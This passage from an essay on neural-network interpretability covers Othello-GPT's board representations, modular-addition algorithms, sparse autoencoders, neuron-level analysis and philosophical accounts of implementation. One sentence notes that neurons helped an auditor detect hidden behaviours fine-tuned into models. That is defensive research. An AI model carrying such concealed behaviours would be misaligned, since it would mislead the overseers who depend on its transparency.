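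Nanda and colleagues also found evidence for the new labels that doesn't depend on the probes. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the network computes ownership. The team also found that the network represents whether the latest move flipped a given disc, a variable few people would have included in a hypothesis about the board. Subtracting that variable's direction reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions seem to depend on it.

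"Mine" and "yours" may not be the final categories either. The linear probes need 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds each direction by combining a vector for the square with a vector for its contents. It reached 99 percent accuracy with just over half as many parameters, and interventions based on it left almost no errors. They suggest that the separate directions may be projections of a more structured representation. But a version that splits each square into a row and a column did about as well, so accuracy and successful interventions don't show which structure the network uses.

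Even "the board" doesn't describe everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in those positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network can respond to an edited board even when it may have another way of finding the moves.

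How well the researchers' categories fit also depends on the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board from a single-layer model, but the model's choice of moves did not depend on that information. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues showing that in another version of Othello-GPT, trained on championship games, two openings that lead to the same board can produce different predictions. Identical boards can therefore be different states for that network, even if a probe can read the board from both.

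### Addition without carrying

A second case involves small networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, here 59. For example, 38 + 47 is 85, which leaves a remainder of 26.

A person would probably add 8 and 7, write down 5 and carry 1, add the tens to get 85, and subtract 59. Neel Nanda and other researchers took apart a small transformer trained on this kind of task and found nothing like that. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure they described the Clock:

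1. Each number becomes an angle, with 59 equal steps to a full turn. The number 38 is at 231.9 degrees and 47 is at 286.8 degrees.
2. The network adds the angles, which gives 518.6 degrees, or one full turn and 158.6 degrees.
3. Each possible answer scores higher the closer its angle is to this total. The number 26 is at 158.6 degrees, so it wins.

The network doesn't carry digits, and 85 doesn't appear anywhere in its computation. It stores an angle x as cos x and sin x, and can add two angles by multiplying these values, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It places the numbers around several circles at once, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers.

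Zhong and colleagues then found that similar networks can learn another procedure, which they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 38 and 47 lies at 259.3 degrees, and doubling this gives 518.6 degrees, the same total as before. The procedure works poorly for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 39, because their midpoint lies almost exactly at the centre, where its angle is hard to read. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another.

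The two procedures predict different scores for a possible answer c to the sum of a and b. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. That gap has no effect in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to treat every position alike. In the second network, the score of the right answer clearly depended on a − b. After they isolated one circle at a time in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its output scores.

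The Clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variation in the same network. A researcher who tested only that formula could have reported a fairly good fit to a procedure the network did not use.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues questioned whether there are really two procedures. They studied groups of neurons in hundreds of networks, including ones that were supposed to use the Clock, and also examined the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the first layer, the midpoints formed a filled disc in both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, but a true Clock should have produced a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

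*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a more abstract description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle in the networks roughly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the circles together leave only one.

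Part of this dispute is about how detailed a description has to be. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differed in how their outputs depended on the inputs, and someone interested in those details has reason to classify them separately. Described in terms of groups and remainders, the networks can still count as the same algorithm, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing the graph differently.

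### What a test for carrying would have reported

If researchers had studied the networks for modular addition with only the school method in mind, their high-level causal model would have had variables for the units digit, the carry and whether to subtract 59. But each network receives a number as a single token, so its input doesn't contain separate digits.

If the researchers had found none of these variables with a linear alignment map, they might have reported that the network had no systematic method and had perhaps memorised the answers. If they had then switched to a flexible non-linear map, they might have reported the opposite and still missed the circles, since such a map can fit even an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

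Language models also seem to use waves, though they are harder to study. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around a circle as it moves forward. In one model, the middle layers combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, which later layers use to produce the answer. A formula for this helix with 9 parameters sometimes fitted the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

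The paper takes this as strong evidence for the Clock algorithm. But the Pizza algorithm also ends with a position on a circle that encodes a + b, so a helix for the answer is better evidence of how the model stores the result than of how it computes it.

It is also too early to say that language models don't carry when they add. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined mistakes in long additions by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 63 and 92 percent of the mistakes came from misaligning one of the numbers or from what the paper calls close carries, where the model carries although the digits add up to 9, or doesn't carry although they add up to 10. These look like a pupil's mistakes, but a model that estimated each sum from a slightly imprecise position on a curve would also confuse 9 with 10.

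One search for a carry variable mostly failed, as described earlier. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that no study has found a representation that changes an output digit and updates the carry correctly without affecting the rest of the calculation. Most studies of addition in language models didn't test problems with carries. The helices could therefore be the main method of addition or only part of it.

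### How the mismatches came to light

The interventions on Othello-GPT did not reveal that the network classified discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Interventions based on black and white left 0.12 errors on average, and those based on "mine" and "yours" left 0.10. Each intervention changed a single position, in which the player to move was already fixed. If it is black's turn, making a disc black and making it "mine" are the same edit.

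An interchange intervention could have distinguished colour from ownership, given the right pairs. Suppose F5 holds a black disc in both the base and the source, but it is black's turn in the base and white's in the source. If the variable is colour, swapping it should change nothing. If it is ownership, the swap changes "mine" to "yours", and the network should predict moves as if the disc were white. A researcher who used only pairs with the same player to move would get equally good scores for both hypotheses.

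Othello-GPT raised suspicion because reading the board seemed to need a more powerful probe than it should. Nanda expected networks to store features along straight directions, but this was far from settled at the time. According to Nanda, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing colour from simpler linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello studies, had expected a truly non-linear representation. A linear probe can also fail because the network really uses a non-linear code, so its failure was only a reason to look further. The neurons with the alternating pattern then suggested the new labels.

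For addition, the waves in the network's weights suggested the Clock. If the network used the Clock, the score of the right answer shouldn't depend on the distance between the two numbers. Accuracy doesn't measure this, and Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza by checking it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the shared disc by looking at whole groups of neurons. In both Othello and addition, researchers had to check something other than whether the original hypothesis predicted the right answers.

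### New words and new chess concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that because human and machine concepts differ, people need new words, both for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They see interpretability as a communication problem. A useful new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information.

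As a proof of concept, they introduced one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. Both are useful, but length and variety are already human concepts, so the examples better support using new words to teach machines than using them to learn from machines. A new word also raises the same doubt as an intervention, because it can change a model's output without naming anything the model used before.

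"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary words, so the Othello researchers already had the vocabulary they needed, but they tried the wrong words first. The procedures for addition needed new names, but people could explain them with school trigonometry. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that the obvious category can be wrong than that human language lacks the right one.

AlphaZero is a better test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond existing human knowledge. They presented each concept to people through example positions, called prototypes, so nobody had to name it first.

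Four top grandmasters took part in a study of whether people could learn the concepts, and all four got better at solving the prototype positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

The result is encouraging, but only four players took part, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with similar positions. It is also mainly evidence about teaching, because a grandmaster can learn something useful from a set of positions without grouping them as AlphaZero does, just as a probe can read colour from a network that stores ownership.

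### Why language models may share more human categories

None of the networks in the clearest cases learned from human text. Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, the small addition networks from sums, and AlphaZero from its own games. Language models, however, learn to predict sentences that people wrote, and those sentences depend on human categories. A model that tracks which country a city is in will predict text about the city better than one that doesn't, so a language model probably has something close to the category "country".

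Some evidence suggests that language models contain familiar categories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model writing a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before the model writes the second, much as a poet might plan ahead.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months, even though months form a cycle of 12. For six months after August, this would mean adding 8 and 6 to get 14. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that later layers then convert 14 into February. The familiar decimal system describes this addition better than the 12-step circle that someone who knew about the small networks might expect. A category taken from an earlier network can therefore mislead researchers, just as a human one can.

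A broader argument is that different networks may converge on the same categories. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that diverse training pushes networks towards representations with the same geometry. Their experiments fit this idea. They trained networks on several variants of Othello, including one where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every variant. In networks trained on two variants at once, directions learned from one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions.

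But these networks all represent ownership, whereas the researchers who first studied Othello-GPT had looked for colour. Different networks can learn the same category without it being the one people would use. The case that language models use human categories therefore rests more on their training text than on a general tendency of networks to converge.

The text that language models are trained on often mentions countries, colours and professions, but it usually gives the answer to a sum without the steps that led to it. A model may therefore share the categories that people name but compute with intermediate variables that nobody has named. Even a shared category can have different boundaries. A model's nearest equivalent of "country" might also include Scotland or the European Union, and a benchmark built only from cities in undisputed countries would not reveal the difference.

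## Whether methods without labels avoid the problem

The first Othello researchers chose labels that didn't fit the network, and DAS can test only the variables a researcher writes down. One response is to look for structure first and interpret it afterwards. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do this by learning their own set of directions. Another option is to study the network's individual neurons, which several groups took up again in 2026. Neither approach needs a concept in advance, but both depend on other assumptions, and somebody still has to name what they find.

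### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction, and only a few features are active at a time. For an activation x, the SAE computes

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The first line turns the activation into a long list of numbers, called latents. The function f sets most of them to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. The second line rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction, d₁ to dₘ, by its latent and adding the results. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B.

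The standard loss, averaged over many activations, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active latents. No term depends on a concept label.

The second term is necessary because there are more directions than dimensions. For example, a layer with two neurons might have three directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The latents (2, 0, 0) rebuild the activation (2, 0) exactly, but so do (3, 1, 1) and infinitely many others. The penalty is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1), so training favors (2, 0, 0).

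The penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. If only the first latent is active, with value z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 1.8 instead of the correct 2. With a larger λ, fewer latents are active, their values are smaller, and the error is larger. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, but the researcher then has to choose k.

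### What the training assumes

Suppose a layer has four neurons, for French, English, formal and casual, and later layers use the language and the tone separately. A formal French text gives the activation (1, 0, 1, 0). An SAE with one direction per neuron represents this with two latents of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one direction per combination, such as "formal French", represents it with a single latent of about 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the SAE with combinations has the lower loss, even though the network never uses those combinations as units.

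The number of latents matters too. With ten languages and ten tones, there are 20 separate features but 100 combinations. An SAE with 20 latents can't give each combination its own latent, so it does better with the separate features. With 100 latents, the penalty favours the combinations again, even though the network is the same.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four popular SAE designs, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

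When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs captured about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. TopK limits the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK limits the total over a batch of inputs. So whether the SAE found the features depended on a technical choice that seems unrelated to concepts.

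When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs captured 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. The test was harder than a real model in one way, because 20 active features crowd 100 dimensions more than the 80 to 320 latents the researchers allowed would crowd Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But it was easier in other ways, because the features were independent of each other and the SAEs had the right settings from the start.

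The results depend on the settings, and nobody knows the right settings for real networks. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features, and work by Leask and colleagues, who conclude that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units. SAEs lack identifiability, meaning that different sets of directions can account for the same activations about equally well. Some features may still be real, since two runs could each find a different part of a large set of real features. But a researcher with a single run can't tell which features depend on that run.

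### How features get names

An SAE produces tens of thousands of latents, each a numbered direction, so researchers usually have a language model name them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a latent most strongly and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activated the latent and 50 random ones that didn't. The score is the share of texts it sorted correctly.

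This checks whether a name helps tell those texts apart, but not whether the name is exactly right. If a latent responds only to port cities, the name "cities" will probably still score high, since few of the 50 random texts will be about inland cities. The describing model also learned its vocabulary from people, and it will give a latent an ordinary name even when the latent follows a pattern that has none.

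### Features in networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
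- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred

They trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions and 32 active at a time. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe them. To score a description, they highlighted words in a text and asked the same model whether those were the words that activated the latent.

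In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks.

The individual features explain much of this. In a fully randomised model, one latent in layer 20 responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model summarised this latent as "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", adding a concept to what was only a response to a token.

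A random network can produce such features because it passes on structure already in the text. Text is sparse because each token appears rarely. If x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same sparse z for the SAE to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

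One of their measures, how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that the features were learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

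Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its descriptions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

That version was less random than it sounds, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have one of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every real feature lies nearly at right angles to a random starting point, so the SAE could still move a direction a long way towards the feature. When the researchers froze the directions, the share of variance captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The descriptions are therefore a weaker test than the reconstruction, since a restriction that ought to have damaged the features barely affected the descriptions.

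### Features of the activations and features of the model

An SAE could find every pattern in the activations and still not show how the network computes. It is trained on the activations of one layer, and these contain patterns from the world that the network may never use.

A network might estimate house prices by adding one amount for floor area and another for the number of rooms. If the homes in the data form clusters, such as studios, family houses and mansions, the layer that holds area and rooms will have the same clusters, and an SAE may give each cluster its own direction. Although the network only adds two numbers and the clusters come from the data, somebody inspecting the features would conclude that the network sorts homes into types.

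The reconstruction term makes this worse because it weights errors in all directions equally, whether or not later layers respond to them. For example, an SAE trained inside an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small also has to reconstruct the large null space, which has no effect on the layer's output.

This argument shows only that the two kinds of feature can differ. Training shapes a layer to be useful to later layers, so its most prominent patterns will often be ones that the network uses. Some methods also take account of part of the network's computation. End-to-end SAEs learn directions that preserve the network's output, and transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Both methods still assume sparsity and require researchers to choose the number of features.

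### The return to single neurons

Researchers can study neurons without training a second model. In an MLP layer, the network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, and each neuron then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. So neurons are units of the network's own computation, while an SAE's directions depend on settings that a researcher chooses.

Researchers had moved away from neurons because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit "for human understanding". In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features.

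The idea reached a wide audience in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. A companion paper followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). Later that month, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026). The three used different criteria for whether a neuron has one job:

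| Source | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Do the contexts that activate one pole of the neuron (its positive or its negative side) belong together? | About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | Do the circuits that the neuron takes part in form one group? | Most neurons have one group, or one that matters far more than the rest |
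| Shone and Dunlap | Does the neuron add two unrelated concepts to the output at once? | It does in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |

Cammarata's criterion depends most openly on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one function that grew, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two functions.

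The cat and car neuron has two jobs if the categories are "cat" and "car", but only one if the category is "V shape". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Similarly, in the small addition networks, a neuron that follows a wave around a circle of 59 numbers could respond most to 0, 12, 24, 35 and 47, a list that looks arbitrary to anyone who isn't thinking of circles. But people are good at finding a shared property in almost any list, so "V shape" is convincing only if other V shapes activate the neuron too.

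Tigges and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping a neuron's activity according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it. They treat similarity of meaning as secondary, because whether a neuron has one meaning "can depend on choices about what constitutes a single concept". But AI agents describe each neuron in English, which reintroduces judgement. From a description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73 percent of the lost performance that could be restored. Because that score depends on the network's own performance, a description that merely sounds right won't do well.

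Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have almost nothing in common, so the neuron has two jobs if we judge by its inputs but only one if we judge by its output.

To read a neuron's output, they use the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to find the concepts a model is about to put into words. The J-lens estimates how a change in one layer would affect the final layer on average, and lists the tokens that become more likely. This makes the reading less dependent on the researcher, but it can express a neuron's effect only in the model's vocabulary of words and word fragments,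 so an effect on an intermediate quantity without a name would be hard to see. A person or a language model must also judge whether two concepts are "unrelated" in meaning.

All three criteria therefore rely on human categories at some point. They differ in how far the network's behaviour can correct the judgement, and the test that replaces a neuron's activity allows the most correction.

Even if each neuron had a clear description, an explanation of one prediction by a large model would still involve a great many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, but they measured this in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent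 in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the older image model AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

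### The case for looking without labels

The best argument for these methods is that they can find something nobody thought to look for. In Othello-GPT, an SAE or a survey of neurons could find "mine" and "yours", which a DAS search for black and white never would. Nobody would have written a high-level causal model with a single variable for both John the hacker's tool and John the evangelist.

A surprising feature is also less likely to be a projection of the researcher's expectations, but only if its behaviour is surprising. A surprising description can still be wrong, as the description of the "Stark" latent was.

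Researchers can then test a feature by intervention, as Tiwari and colleagues did when they removed SAE features from a model that was judging statements. The test needs care because an SAE's imperfect reconstruction by itself moves the activation away from its natural range. Intervention can also reintroduce labels. Korznikov and colleagues edited facts in the RAVEL benchmark by training a mask to select which latents to swap between entities such as Paris and Tokyo. This training requires someone to specify which attribute should change, and the mask can select from 73,728 latents.

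With this mask, an ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher sparsity settings. The version whose directions stayed near their random starting points did as well or better, reaching 0.78. The version with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, which Korznikov and colleagues call surprisingly good. But an intervention that does nothing scores nearly 0.5 on this kind of average, so the random directions achieved little. The ordinary SAE had learned something useful for editing, but its success doesn't show that its directions are the network's own.

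Neurons allow a simpler test because they need no training beyond the model's own. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used the neurons' output vectors to steer several open models. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had fine-tuned into models. The auditor began without the right label, and the result could be checked against a known answer.

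## What it takes for a concept to be the network's own

Even if a hypothesis matches a network perfectly, it may not describe how the network works. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar question since the 1980s, about what makes it true that a physical object runs a particular program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from the object's states to the program's states counts, almost everything runs almost every program.

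### The rock and the wall

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a program that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven one-minute stretches, and call the rock's states during them s₁ to s₇.
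3. Let A stand for being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let B stand for being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires.

For a different program, we only have to group the stretches differently.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes the same point about a wall. The wall supposedly runs the word processor WordStar because some pattern of its molecule movements has the program's structure. Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall, but he thinks this misses the real problem. He argues that computational states are "not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". If he is right, every algorithm that researchers find in a neural network is structure they have imposed on it.

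### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would happen from states a given run never reaches. The rock might have behaved differently if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. So an object runs a program only if the right transitions would occur reliably from every state.

Chalmers then shows that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With enough clock and dial states to label, the object meets the requirement for every program without inputs. Programs with inputs require more, but a dial and a record of past inputs are enough. If we add both to a device that always outputs 0, it counts as running a program that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either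 way. This is because every history of inputs leaves the device in a different state, and the mapping can label that state with the one the prime-checker would be in.

The remedy is to consider programs whose state has several parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the object, and the regions must affect each other according to the program's rules, for every combination of their states. An object can then fake running the program only if every region records the state of all the others. With three parts, such an object would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that these objects are still possible in principle. He suggests excluding them by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

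### Why neural networks bring the worry back

The same trick requires almost nothing extra in a neural network. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues uses maps that fit any algorithm to any network that solves the algorithm's task. These maps record the entire input in each new coordinate, just as each region of the exploding object records everything. The object explodes because its parts have only finitely many values, so longer records need more room. The proof avoids this by treating coordinates as real numbers, which can hold a record of any length, and a network has a fixed number of layers anyway.

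Chalmers's requirement that the parts occupy separate regions would exclude these maps, but it would also exclude the rotations that DAS learns. Those rotations were needed for the hierarchical equality network because its two equalities were spread over shared neurons. Chalmers concedes that the requirement may be too strict even for ordinary computers, since virtual memory moves a value from place to place. But if the parts may overlap in any way, the requirement no longer excludes anything.

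### Implementation after a change of variables

Geiger and colleagues replace the requirement of separate regions with a more flexible two-step condition. First, a translation describes the system in new variables without losing information, as rotating an activation does. Then a constructive abstraction groups these variables and ignores some differences between their values.

Their hand-built network for the equality task shows the grouping step. One unit outputs x₁ − x₂ if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Together they output (2, 0) for the inputs 5 and 3, (0, 2) for 3 and 5, and (0, 0) for 4 and 4. If we group the two units into one variable that records only whether their outputs are equal, that variable represents whether the first two objects match. The grouping works here without any translation, but the trained network needs a rotation first.

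On this account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some allowed translation of the system. Interventions on the algorithm must also match operations on the system. These operations can be simple, such as setting a neuron to a value, but they can also replace the rules that parts of the system use to compute their values.

The definition deliberately leaves open which translations to allow. If we allow only rotations, it is close to what DAS tests. If we allow every reversible function, the theorem applies and every network implements every algorithm for its task.

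### Two circuits for the same task

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small circuits for the equality task. Each takes two pairs of binary inputs and outputs 1 if the inputs match in both pairs or in neither.

- The two-comparison circuit stores whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches. Its output is 1 if these two values are equal.
- The stored-answer circuit stores whether the left pair matches and, as its other value, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. Its output copies the stored answer.

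| Input | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Two-comparison circuit stores | Stored-answer circuit stores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | yes | no | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | no | yes | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | no | no | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The stored-answer circuit has no variable for whether the right pair matches, but we can work that out from its two stored values, which are equal exactly when the right pair matches. The same rule translates in the other direction, since the answer is 1 exactly when the left and right comparisons are equal.

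Now take (0, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 1) as the source, and swap the right comparison. Neither pair should then match, so the output should be 1. In the two-comparison circuit, copying the value turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), and the output is 1. Copying the second value in the stored-answer circuit leaves (0, 0) unchanged, and the output stays at 0. With the translation, the swap goes like this:

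1. The base's stored values (0, 0) become left 0, right 1. The source's stored values (1, 0) become left 1, right 0.
2. Taking the right comparison from the source gives left 0, right 0.
3. These are equal, so translating back gives the stored values (0, 1).
4. The circuit copies the stored answer and outputs 1.

This works for every pair of inputs, so the stored-answer circuit has a perfect IIA for a comparison that it doesn't store.

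### Does the circuit represent the missing comparison?

The two stored values certainly carry information about the right pair. It is much less clear that the circuit uses this information, because only the translation combines the two values. If we delete the left comparison, the stored-answer circuit still answers every question correctly, while the two-comparison circuit can no longer do the task.

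Geiger and colleagues discuss the parallel puzzle about the left comparison, which the circuit stores but doesn't read. They conclude that whatever represents the comparison here must be an operation on the circuit rather than a set of internal states. To make the circuit behave as if the left pair matched, we set its left value to 1 and replace the rule for the answer with "do the third and fourth inputs match?". When the left pair does match, this operation doesn't change the circuit's behavior, so in a sense the circuit was already representing the match. This view is consistent, but it makes a representation something we could do to the circuit, while most people who say that a network represents a concept mean something that is present in it.

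The answer also depends on details the diagram leaves out. The correct output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the four inputs is even. A stored-answer circuit could therefore count the 1s without comparing any pair, or it could compare both pairs inside the rule for the answer. If it compares the pairs, the missing comparison exists, and we would find it by examining the circuit in more detail.

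Limiting which translations we allow would also change the conclusion. Suppose the two stored values were coordinates of an activation and later layers read only the answer. Then no linear swap could transfer the right comparison, for the same reason that no linear probe can read black and white from ownership and turn in Othello-GPT. So the circuit implements the two comparisons if we allow any reversible function, but not if we allow only rotations.

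### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations can fit the same network even without unusual translations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it almost exhaustively.

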